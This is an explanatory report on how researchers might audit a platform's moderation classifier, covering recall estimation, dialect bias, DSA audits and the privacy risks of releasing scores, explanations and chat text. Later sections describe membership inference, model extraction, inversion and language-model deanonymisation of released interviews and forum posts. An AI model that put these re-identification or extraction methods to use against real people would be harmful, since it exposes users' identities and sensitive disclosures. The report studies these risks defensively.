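Wei and colleagues tested this approach in a simulation and on Reddit. They argue that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall, because wrong flags interfere with freedom of expression and misses can leave people exposed to discrimination. Platforms also have a freedom to conduct a business, which limits how much reading the law can demand of them, so the researchers looked for an unbiased estimate of recall that requires little reading.

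The researchers ran the simulation on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. They built a crude filter from ten keywords, which caught only a third of the toxic comments even though its accuracy was nearly 95%. They then treated the labels as hidden and counted how many they would have to reveal to estimate the share of toxic comments that remained (4.1%) to within a fifth of its value. They used a language model to sort the comments into bands, and a small pilot sample from each band to decide where more labels would help most. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. With a poor sorting model, people have to label more comments, but the estimate is not biased because they still judge every sampled comment.

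The researchers looked for personal attacks in comments posted to six Reddit forums in December 2022. They calculated that stratification would reduce the amount of reading by 15% to 42%. It saves more reading in the invented Pigeon example because all the violations found in that example were just below the threshold. Estimated recall on Reddit ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. Both figures are upper limits because the researchers counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. They did this because they could read the comments that moderators had left up but had incomplete records of those removed. The legal forum's moderators also remove many off-topic comments, which may have inflated its figure.

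Even this partial view depended on Pushshift, an outside archive. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that Reddit's move to paid data access in 2023 ended access to Pushshift. To calculate recall properly, researchers would also need the comments that moderators had removed.

Researchers have to read more posts to estimate the rate of a rarer violation. According to Wei and colleagues, a random sample needs about 9,500 posts to estimate a violation rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value, and about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Pigeon's self-harm classifier leaves 999,000 messages unflagged, 100 of which it should have flagged. Researchers would have to read about 490,000 of the unflagged messages to estimate that rate with the same precision, using the same formula with a correction for the limited number of messages.

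Measuring what a classifier misses therefore means reading posts by people it never flagged. Of the 2,000 posts in the random hate speech sample, 1,992 broke no rule. Pigeon can limit this exposure by drawing the sample itself and releasing only each post's text and score band, without the date, author or exact score. The researchers should supply the random numbers that determine the selection, so that Pigeon cannot pick posts that make its classifier look good.

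Pigeon could also have a language model judge the unflagged posts so that no stranger reads them, but the model's mistakes would bias the estimate. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) compared a language model's labels with a human reader's on 194 conversations. The model had to pick out conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or delegating a task. It found 78% of the conversations the human had picked, but the human agreed with only 35% of the model's picks. With those error rates, if a model put 20% of posts in a category, the true share would be about 9%. A model could still sort posts into bands, as in the Reddit study, as long as people judge the sample.

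### Comparing dialects without asking every user

For the dialect question, the researchers can start with the 1,000 messages that Pigeon's self-harm classifier flagged. In the example from the first section, 175 of these are in the dialect, and 25 of those flags (14%) are right, compared with 375 of the other 825 (45%). The gap is suspicious but does not prove unequal treatment. If dialect speakers wrote about self-harm less often, a larger share of their flags would be wrong even with a classifier that treated everyone alike.

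To rule this out, the researchers need the number of acceptable messages in each group. Pigeon can supply estimates of both numbers without releasing any more text. The researchers can then calculate the false positive rates given in the first section, 0.15% for dialect messages and 0.05% for the others.

Someone still has to decide which messages are in the dialect. There are several ways to do this, each with its own errors:

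| Method | Information about users | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Software infers dialect from the text | A guess about every message | Speakers who write formally, and outsiders who borrow phrases |
| Fluent readers label a sample | Text, seen by people who may know the author | Ambiguous messages and disagreement between readers |
| Users state their dialect in a survey | A voluntary answer linked to their messages | Differences between people who answer and people who don't |
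| Researchers compare regions or open groups | No label for any individual | Other differences between the places, and speakers of both kinds in each |

Software is the only practical way to sort a million messages, but its mistakes can hide the difference that researchers are looking for. Suppose it recognises 80% of dialect messages and wrongly labels 5% of the others as dialect. It will label 125,000 messages as dialect, and 45,000 of those labels will be wrong. The measured false positive rates will be 0.114% for messages labelled as dialect and 0.052% for the rest, so a threefold difference will look only slightly more than twofold.

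If the researchers know the software's error rates, they can correct for them. Here, 64% of the messages labelled as dialect really are, as are 2.3% of the rest. If *d* is the true false positive rate for dialect messages and *o* is the rate for others, then:

0.64*d* + 0.36*o* = 0.114%

0.023*d* + 0.977*o* = 0.052%

Solving the two equations gives back the original rates, 0.15% and 0.05%. The calculation uses only group totals, so Pigeon can run the software internally without giving the researchers a dialect label for any author. But the researchers need a separate test sample, ideally from people who have said whether they speak the dialect, to learn how often the software is wrong.

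The correction also assumes that the software is equally reliable on flagged and unflagged messages, which it may not be. If the software identifies the dialect partly by the idiom about dying, it will label as dialect many of the messages that the self-harm classifier wrongly flags, including some by outsiders who borrowed the phrase. The difference between the groups would look larger than it is. Fluent readers should therefore check a sample of the flagged messages separately.

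Self-reports avoid much of this guesswork. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked participants for their age and gender because inferring gender from names often fails when the names are ambiguous, which is a particular concern in India. But groups of volunteers are small. Only four of the 21 demographic differences that looked reliable individually remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

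None of these methods makes it easy to compare recall. The classifier misses 25 cries for help among 99,825 unflagged dialect messages, or about one in 4,000. Score bands may not help much, because a classifier that recognises little of the dialect may score the missed messages near zero. Researchers could sort the messages with a model that handles the dialect better, or write their own test messages.

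### Evidence that needs no release by the platform

To build a test set for the dialect question, fluent speakers would write pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in the standard language. If a joke scores 0.9 in the dialect and 0.1 in the standard version, the wording must be responsible. The researchers don't use any user's words or have to guess anyone's ethnicity. They can also write 500 cries for help instead of searching for them among about a million real messages.

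Researchers can't use a test set to estimate how often people write such messages, so they can't tell how many users the fault affects. Invented messages may also be clearer than real ones. Researchers also need a way to run the messages through the classifier. OpenAI offers its moderation models to developers, but Pigeon's classifier is internal, and results from another company's model would not establish how Pigeon's behaves. Pigeon could run the test itself and return the scores. The researchers should then keep some messages back for a later test, in case Pigeon adjusts the classifier to pass the first one.

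Researchers can also open test accounts and post the messages on Pigeon. This shows what Pigeon does with them, including the effects of its threshold and any human review, but not how close a message came to removal. Pigeon may treat new accounts differently from established ones, or close them as fakes. Posts about suicide could upset other users, so researchers should post in a group that contains only their own accounts, though Pigeon might moderate an open group differently.

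In data donation, users download their own records and give them to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, containing 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They recruited and paid participants through Clickworker, a site for small online jobs. Each participant requested an export from OpenAI, and a script in the participant's browser removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers before the upload.

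In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the 36 participants, all undergraduates at an American university, uploaded their full histories to a secure server, and only then did the researchers anonymise them for analysis. Removing identifiers in the browser before upload is safer, because a breach of the server cannot expose names that never reached it.

The browser script could not remove every personal detail. Participants had written about their workplaces, events in their lives and other people, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that no automatic method removes such details reliably. They decided not to publish the conversations and instead released labels for each one, with the participant's age, gender and country. They plan to let academics apply for some of the text under an agreement that forbids re-identification. The other people mentioned in the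 conversations have not consented to the collection or sharing of this data.

Donation also produces a selective sample. Two-thirds of the participants were men, the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and all of them did paid tasks online and were willing to hand over their histories. People who have told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may refuse, or delete those conversations first. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not make up for the missing conversations.

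Neither study examined moderation, but Pigeon's researchers could adapt the method. Donors can say which dialect they speak and what they meant by a message, which is often better evidence than a stranger's reading. If 400 dialect speakers gave 250 messages each and were typical of the group, their 100,000 messages would include about 150 false positives and 25 missed cries for help. These would be weaker evidence if a few donors had written most of the misclassified messages. The researchers would also need a record of which messages Pigeon had hidden, and an export might not include one.

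### What commissioned auditors tested

The auditors that platforms hire under the DSA can inspect data that outsiders never see, including unflagged posts. But they can assess compliance without measuring recall themselves, which would require reading a fresh sample of posts to find what the classifier missed. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of 19 audit reports from the first round, compares the work with financial auditing. A bank's auditor examines the procedures for spotting suspicious activity rather than every transaction, and a platform's auditor could similarly check the process that produces the moderation figures. Such checks can expose poor reporting, and the study found that the audits revealed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties.

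Platforms also help to set the standard they must meet. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) drew attention to compliance benchmarks that platforms had set themselves. In the audit report on Google Play for the year to May 2025, Google lists legal interpretations and operational benchmarks among its own responsibilities. An auditor could confirm that a platform had met such a benchmark even if the result showed little about which people its moderation classifier fails.

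In the second round of audits, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, according to Compact (2026), a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing. Only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. The audit firm KPMG (2026) still found that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult for platforms.

X replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor between the two rounds. The report X (2025) published describes BDO's task as obtaining "reasonable assurance" about compliance. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), BDO withheld judgment on duties where the Commission was investigating possible breaches.

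*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the reports available on 1 December, when platforms were still publishing them. In one audit it describes, Pornhub had argued that site-wide age verification would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI was judging whether a safeguard was adequate, which an auditor can do without calculating a classifier's error rate.

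Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not show whether companies keep users safe. In its 2026 risk assessment, for example, TikTok states that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. To find out, someone would have to watch a sample of the videos that TikTok did not label.

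## What scores and explanations reveal

Even if Pigeon gave the researchers only the table of codes, scores and flags from the first section, without any text, anyone who connected a row to its author would learn that Pigeon's software had flagged that person as suicidal. An author identified from a similar row produced by an extremism classifier could lose a job or a visa.

When a flag is wrong, leaving out the text can even make things worse for the author, because a reader who might have recognized the message as a joke sees only the flag.

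Exact scores reveal more than flags do. If each code stands for an author instead of a message, the table shows how each person's messages changed over time. Suppose someone's scores rose from 0.1 to 0.7 in a month. Pigeon did nothing because the scores never crossed its threshold of 0.8, but the table would suggest that this person's mental health was getting worse. Pigeon can prevent this by giving every message its own code and replacing exact scores with bands. The researchers could then no longer count how many messages Pigeon would have flagged at a threshold inside a band.

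A person's presence in a dataset may reveal something sensitive about them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) makes this point about training data from sources such as mental health studies or addiction programmes, where everyone included shares the same sensitive fact. Likewise, if Pigeon releases only messages flagged for self-harm, deleting the column of flags does not hide that every message was flagged. Mixing flagged and unflagged messages avoids this problem, as long as the flags stay in a separate file until readers have judged the messages.

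### Explaining one flagged sentence

Suppose a dialect speaker writes "Sam sang at the wedding and I died", meaning that the singing was hilarious. Pigeon's classifier gives the message a score of 0.86, and Pigeon hides it. There are several ways to explain the result:

| Explanation | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Word weights | "died" added 0.61 to the score, "I" added 0.14, and the other six words added very little |
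| Gradients | How fast the score would change with each of the numbers that represent the words inside the model |
| Counterfactual | With "laughed" in place of "died", the score would have been 0.07 |
| Influential training examples | The training messages that did most to produce this score, such as one that another user wrote after a funeral |
| Simple global copy | A few rules that imitate the classifier on all messages, such as "flag short messages that contain both 'I' and 'died'" |

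Two common methods produce word weights. LIME deletes words at random, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates each word's average effect over every combination of the other words. An eight-word sentence has 256 combinations, including the empty one, and each added word doubles that number, so SHAP often has to approximate for longer texts.

Gradients are much more detailed, because a model may represent each word by hundreds of numbers and the gradient contains a value for each one. A program can read these values, although a person can't.

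A method that finds influential training examples estimates how the model's error on this sentence would change if Pigeon had left a particular message out of the training data, and gives the messages with the largest effect as the explanation. These messages might show the researchers where the fault came from, for example if annotators had mistaken the idiom for a statement about suicide. Word weights or a counterfactual would be enough to show that the idiom caused the flag.

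### Whom an attack harms, and how it starts

An attacker may use explanations to learn about the training data, the explained message or the classifier itself.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, so it can harm the people who supplied that data. The attacker must already have the message and learns only whether Pigeon trained its classifier on it. This matters little if Pigeon used a random selection of messages, but if it used conversations from a crisis line, the result can show that the message's author had contacted one.

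Model inversion reconstructs private information from a model's outputs. It can recover a training record or the item that an explanation describes. In the wedding example, recovering the item would harm the author and perhaps Sam.

In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of the classifier. The platform immediately loses control of a model it paid to develop, and users may be harmed later because the attacker can take time to study the copy and prepare an attack on their data.

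Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on these attacks, compare 25 studies that used explanations. Thirteen concern extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion, with one study counted twice. They distinguish five ways in which an explanation reaches an attacker:

| Route | How it could happen at Pigeon |
|---|---|
| The service returns it to the attacker | Pigeon explains hidden messages to their authors, and one author submits thousands |
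| The attacker works it out | Someone scores many versions of a sentence and calculates the word weights |
| An explanation made for someone else leaks | A thief takes a researcher's laptop with explanations of users' messages |
| The attacker has privileged access | An employee misuses information from training or debugging |
| The platform publishes a global copy | The rules appear in the appendix to a research paper |

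Switching off explanations does not stop an attacker who can work them out from scores, and limiting queries does not help once a file of explanations has leaked. When Pigeon gives such a file to vetted researchers, the main new danger is a leak. The usual protections against leaks are encryption, restricted access and a deletion date.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

A successful attack on a service that provides explanations doesn't prove that the explanations were to blame. The scores alone might have been enough. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the extra leakage from an explanation as a difference:

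extra leakage = *M*(*A* | *o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*A* | *o*, *K*, *Q*)

*M* measures the success of the attack *A*. The attacker has the classifier's output *o*, background knowledge *K* and a number of queries *Q*. Only the first term includes the explanation *e*, so everything else has to stay the same.

In one experiment they review, Ezzeddine and colleagues tested membership inference on recordings of brain activity. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them. Many other studies changed the method of attack as well as the explanation. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter, then queried the model repeatedly. Their attack beat earlier ones by a wide margin, but a version without explanations also improved substantially on them.

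### Was this message in the training data?

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal training data. They trained classifiers on six data sets: shopping histories, hospital stays in Texas, records of diabetic patients, census entries and two collections of small photographs. The attacker received a record with its gradient and decided whether the classifier had trained on that record. Half of the records were training data, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

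The attack relies on a side effect of training, which pushes the boundary between a classifier's categories away from the training examples. Small changes to a training example therefore hardly affect its score, and the values in its gradient are all close to zero. Gradient values vary more for records near the boundary, which are more often new to the classifier. The attacker calculates the variance of each record's gradient values and treats every record whose variance is below a cut-off as training data.

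The researchers ran 100 attacks on each data set. The method worked on the shopping histories and the Texas hospital stays, but not on the other four. It failed on the photographs because gradients varied too much from one to the next, and on the diabetic patients and census entries because those models had hardly overfitted; they did about as well on new records as on their training data. The census model was right 85% of the time on both, while the Texas model was right on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, also identifies overfitting as a main cause of membership inference.

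Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the explanation revealed anything more to an attacker who also knew the size of the model's error on each record. Anyone with an exact score and the right answer can calculate that error. By the formula above, the extra leakage in these tests was close to zero.

However, averages can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with near certainty, but does no better than chance on the rest, will look almost useless on average. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, therefore measured how many training records ("members") an attack finds when it may misidentify only one non-member in 1,000 as a member. Their attack trains extra models with and without a given record, then checks which group's explanations are more like the target model's. On CIFAR-10, a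 standard collection of photographs, the older variance method found 0.12% of members from one type of gradient explanation, hardly better than chance, while the new method found 2.52%. On a common overall measure, where guessing scores 0.5, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.61.

The reliability of such an accusation depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 messages, and Pigeon was trained on 100 of them. The attack finds 10% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others as training data.

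1. It correctly accuses 10 of the 100 members.
2. It wrongly accuses about 10 of the 9,900 non-members.
3. About half of its accusations are right.

If it wrongly accused 1% of the others, there would be 99 false accusations, and only about one accusation in eleven would be right. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates who are members, *t* the share of members found and *f* the share of non-members wrongly accused, then:

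precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the 2.52% that Huang and colleagues measured, about one accusation in five would be right in this example.

Jebreel and colleagues use the formula to argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They reviewed 61 combinations of attack and data set, assuming that 10% of candidates were members. None of the attacks relied on explanations. Only 16 combinations had a precision of at least 95%, and none of those met all the other conditions, which were that the model had not overfitted and performed well enough for real use, and that the attack needed only a practical amount of computing. They add that people can plausibly deny being in the training data when the inference is less than certain.

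Their standard suits an attacker who wants proof, but a suspicious employer may act on much less. In the example with 10,000 messages, the attack raises the chance that an accused author's message was in the training data from 1% to about 50%. If the classifier was trained on crisis-line conversations, such accusations could do serious damage, even though about half of the accused had never contacted the line.

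### Stronger attacks and a cheap defence

The 10% in the example is close to a result in *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026). *DeepLeak* tested attacks on 15 explanation methods across three image datasets, with an attacker who saw only the explanations. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 10.38% of members from smoothed gradients and 10.26% from LIME. Shokri and colleagues had found no leak from either method, but a platform can no longer rely on those earlier tests to treat the two methods as safe.

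The result depends heavily on how the attack was trained. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained theirs in the usual way, on members and non-members from the same source, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members. The stronger version trained on non-members from a different source, so part of what it learned may have been how to tell the sources apart. An attacker might have the same advantage when comparing Pigeon's training messages with posts from another site, but might not when trying to pick them out from Pigeon's other messages.

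The researchers also tested defences that leave the classifier unchanged. For some methods they capped the largest weights, set the smallest to zero and added random noise, and for others they searched for safer settings. They report that leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%. For smoothed gradients on CIFAR-10, the share of members found fell from 10.38% to 0.84%. For Anchors, a method that explains results with if-then rules, the share fell from 45.44% to 14.16%, which is still high.

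The reported average loss of usefulness is no more than 3.3%, but usefulness here means how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that always gave every word the same weight would score perfectly. Before accepting such a defence, Pigeon's researchers should check that explanations still give "died" a high weight in sentences where they already know it caused the flag.

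### Explanations that quote the training data

Explanations that show influential training examples make membership inference almost trivial. An attacker submits a message and checks whether the explanation includes it. Shokri and colleagues tried this on three small data sets, with five examples in each explanation. Between 21% and 63% of training records appeared in their own explanations, with no risk of false positives.

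The attacker can also recover records they did not already have. The researchers used a method that steers its queries away from examples it has already seen, and recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training records from a set of dog and fish pictures. The same method recovered only 4% to 5% of the records in the hospital and census data, which described each person with far fewer features.

Unusual records were often the most exposed. A few of the dog and fish pictures also showed birds. When each explanation contained a single example, 64% of these bird pictures appeared in their own explanations, against 16% of all pictures. In the hospital data, 61% of records of children under ten did, against 33% of all records. Not every minority was more exposed. In the census data, the rate for Black people was 9%, slightly below the 10% average. Still, if Pigeon's training data contains only a few messages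 in the dialect, an explanation meant to expose unfair treatment of its speakers may reveal their messages more often than other people's.

### Copying the classifier

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) compared how quickly an attacker can copy a model with and without gradients. They trained a network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, then trained a copy that could learn only by querying the original. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries when they returned gradients, but needed 1,000 when they returned only predictions.

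Each image has 784 pixels, and a gradient contains one number for each. For the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the complete list of weights, so one query is enough to copy the model. Smoothing the gradients, which makes them easier for people to interpret, gave practically no protection. With larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold, and they helped very little in one test where the copy had a different design from the original.

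By the same reasoning, word weights are safer for a platform than gradients. If Pigeon used a simple filter with a weight for each of 20,000 words, a full gradient would disclose all 20,000, while word weights for the sentence about the wedding would disclose eight. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an explanation limited to the words in a message still contains far fewer numbers than a full gradient.

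Counterfactuals give a different kind of help to someone copying a classifier, because each one shows a point just across the classifier's boundary. In a study Oksuz and colleagues review, Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of census records. Offering several different counterfactuals for each record made copying even easier, although users may also find having alternatives more helpful.

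### Working back to the message

With text, an attacker may not need to reconstruct anything, because a list of weights for the words "Sam", "sang", "wedding" and "died" already contains most of the message.

Pigeon could delete the words and release only the numbers, but the words might still be recoverable. In a simple filter, a word has the same weight wherever it occurs. Someone who can get explanations for their own sentences can quickly learn that "died" has a weight of 0.61, then search the released file for 0.61. In a modern classifier, the weight also depends on the surrounding words, so the match would be less certain.

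Luo and colleagues carried out a similar attack on tables of personal data, using services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo's team first submitted its own records to learn how the inputs related to SHAP-style explanations, then used another person's explanation to estimate that person's private data. Toma and Kikuchi showed that for a linear model with exact values, an attacker can recover the input without error.

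Duddu and Boutet inferred people's race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never received that information, because other features were related to it. Similarly, in the dialect study, the pattern of weights could still suggest who speaks the dialect even if Pigeon removed every dialect label from a file.

Attacks on the explained record work even if that record was never in the training data. Training a classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, therefore does not protect the author of a message that Pigeon explains later. It can still protect the people in the training data. Huang and colleagues found that it made their membership attacks much less successful while the models remained accurate.

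### How much of this applies to text?

Most of these experiments used images or tables. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) notes that earlier research on the privacy risks of explanations had focused on these formats, and in 2026 Oksuz and colleagues still found little work on text. Most evidence on text comes from classifiers that returned no explanations.

*Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (2021) describes an attack on a spam filter, which works much like a moderation classifier. The attack was right 65% to 90% of the time, but like the averages above, this figure does not show whether it could identify anyone with confidence. Jebreel and colleagues give more useful figures for an attack on a classifier of newsgroup posts, which found 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 10% of the candidates were members, about 74% of those it flagged would be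 members, and if 1% were, about 20% would be. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) and *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023) describe attempts to recover the training text itself.

It is hard to predict whether a large moderation classifier would leak more or less than these models. Membership inference is generally less precise when the training data is large and varied. Many messages are also so short and common that thousands of people have written them, so learning that "I died" was in the training data identifies nobody. But genuine statements about suicide are rare and often long and personal. A platform may have few examples to train on and may use them repeatedly, which encourages overfitting. Pigeon could measure how much its own classifier leaks by running a membership attack before the release, once with scores alone and once with explanations, and comparing the results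 at a low false-positive rate.

### Would explanations help people evade moderation?

Platforms also worry that people will use explanations to get around their classifiers. A counterfactual is close to an instruction, since it shows which change would have kept a message up. Milli and colleagues mention that a model may be easier to game once it is no longer secret.

This is a good reason not to attach detailed explanations to every removal notice, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a few researchers, because Pigeon can limit who sees them, how many queries each person makes and what leaves the workspace. People who want to evade a classifier can also post different versions of a message and see which ones stay up, so secrecy only slows them down.

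Researchers still have to publish their results. They can safely report that the classifier hides a harmless idiom, because that is of little use to anyone trying to get harmful content past it. A list of harmful phrases that the classifier misses would help such a person much more. The researchers could give that list to Pigeon and publish only the rate of misses, or wait to publish until Pigeon has corrected the fault. If Pigeon still objects on security grounds, the coordinator has to consider the objection.

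### Choosing which explanations to release

For the dialect study, Pigeon could avoid most of the risk to authors by providing explanations for how its model scored the researchers' own test messages, described in the previous section. These explanations could still reveal something about the training data and the model.

Pigeon could release totals to show whether the idiom also causes errors in real messages. It might report that "died" had the largest weight in 110 of the 150 dialect messages it had wrongly flagged. It should leave out words that only a few people used, because a nickname or village name could identify someone.

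Pigeon has to protect every kind of output it releases. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding noise to a model's scores did little against attackers who also had its explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe another weak defence, which slightly altered explanations to prevent attackers from copying the model but changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy did better, bringing copying closer to the level possible without counterfactuals.

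| Explanation | Mainly at risk | Defence | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | The author and people mentioned in the message | Explain the researchers' own sentences, or release totals over many messages | No check of individual users' messages, and rare phrases disappear |
| Gradients | The platform's model and users in the training data | Release word weights instead | Small, unless the auditor needs gradients for a technical test |
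| Counterfactuals | The platform's model | Limit queries and alternatives, and generate them with differential privacy | A less exact picture of what changes the classifier's verdict |
| Influential training examples | Users in the training data | Keep the examples in a secure processing environment and release only totals by type | Harder to show outsiders which training messages caused a fault |
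| Simple global copy | Users in the training data and the platform's model | Test it for leaks before publication, since nobody can recall it afterwards | A delay, and a simpler copy may miss faults that affect few people |

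## What posts and conversations reveal after names are removed

The dialect study needs the text of some messages. Deleting names and phone numbers protects users less than it seems to, because text can identify its author in other ways. A combination of individually harmless details may fit only one person. Spelling and favourite phrases may match other things the author has written. Anyone who pastes a sentence from a public post into a search engine may find the original post and the account name.

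Messages that Pigeon's classifier did not flag are still visible in open groups, so a word-for-word search finds them more easily than the ones Pigeon hid. If the researchers quoted an unflagged cry for help in a paper, readers could search for the quote and find its author. The researchers should paraphrase the message or invent a similar one instead. A private conversation with a chatbot can also become searchable if the user publishes what the chatbot wrote. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-generated text.

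### How four details identify a nurse

Ines, an invented user, writes three messages in an open Pigeon group for shift workers. In the first, she mentions that she turned 34 last week. In the second, she complains about parking at the hospital in Westhaven, a town of 90,000, where she is a nurse. In the third, she writes that she has slept badly since a flood closed her ward on 3 March, and that some nights she hopes not to wake up. The classifier flags the third message. Pigeon deletes her name and gives the researchers all three messages for context.

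| What a reader learns | Share who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses Pigeon | | 50,000,000 |
| She lives in Westhaven | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 |
| She is 34 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| She is a nurse | 3 in 100 | 6 |
| A flood closed her ward on 3 March | 1 in 6 | 1 |

Deleting the town wouldn't fix this if only one hospital in the country lost a ward to a flood that day. A reader could find the town in a local news report, and the ward probably has only one nurse aged 34. Pigeon has to consider the details together, which means finding every detail that implies another.

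Suppose the mention of the flood is removed along with the name, so that six nurses fit the remaining details. The dialect study needs each message labelled by dialect, and Ines speaks the one being studied. If one person in ten speaks it, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the other five nurses does, in which case the label would single her out again.

Her colleagues could identify her without this arithmetic, because they already know who worked on the ward and who has just had a birthday. They are also the people she would least want to read the third message.

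### From AOL and Netflix to language models

Long before chatbots, researchers and reporters showed that a few details can identify someone. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out about 87% of the US population. In August 2006 AOL published some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters from The New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

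In 2006, Netflix released film ratings without subscribers' names for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to link a subscriber to a public profile on the film website IMDb.

Until recently, re-identification attacks needed either structured data or a patient investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue that language models mainly reduce the cost. The models pick up the same clues in ordinary prose that a skilled person would, but for a few dollars a profile.

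### What people disclose to chatbots

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators offered free access to the models to people who agreed to share what they wrote, and ran the text through Presidio, a Microsoft redaction tool, before releasing it. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) checked 5,000 of the English conversations with a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service. More than 70% of the queries still contained text that this detector flagged as personal information.

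That figure overstates how many people a reader could identify. Most of what the detector found was names of people and organisations, and some of those people were characters in stories. It also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories, such as email and postal addresses, almost all the labels were correct, including one for a passport number, and many of the details belonged to real people.

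Mireshghallah and colleagues often found personal information in unexpected places in WildChat conversations, including 48% of translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and forms. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that detectors of personal information do not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of the conversations. The researchers caution that people may have chosen WildChat because they considered their tasks sensitive, so the rates may not hold for chatbots in general. They found a similar mix of identifiers in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to post.

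Wen and Li (2026) report in *AgentDoxx* that LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million conversations, relies on the same kind of redaction as WildChat. Nobody can take back either collection, so a detail that seemed harmless at release may identify someone years later, when a matching page appears online.

### Experiments with released interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they use AI at work. It had removed some identifying details. Three teams then tried to find out who the interviewees were, using language models that could search the web:

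| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | Compared each interview with the publication, and rejected a seventh match |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | Rejected two more that the interviews contradicted |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Required the same name in at least three of up to four runs |

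The success rates of 25% and 27% in the first two studies apply only to scientists who had described identifiable projects. The matches were 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists interviewed. Wen and Li's 43 matches were 3.4% of the whole collection. Their check shows that the model's answers were consistent, but not whether they were correct, and none of the teams had a list of the real names to check them against. In Wen and Li's first pass, the model reported a confident match for 124 interviews, but 60 of these were false leads in which it had only found the published dataset.

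To measure errors properly, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 interviews based on the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 set-ups, and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. The models also rated their own confidence. For the six strongest set-ups that could search, only 18% to 45% of all names given were right, but 89% to 97% were right when the model was highly confident. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

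Mistaken identifications also harm people. Someone who publicly matched 100 flagged Pigeon messages to names, and got 90 right, would falsely claim that ten uninvolved people had written about suicide. Those ten could not easily disprove it, because the file has no names to check against.

Lermen and colleagues obtained similar results with forum posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the links and other direct identifiers were deleted, the model identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 89,000 forum accounts. The attack found 45% of the matching accounts when set so that 99% of its matches were right, while a method modelled on the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

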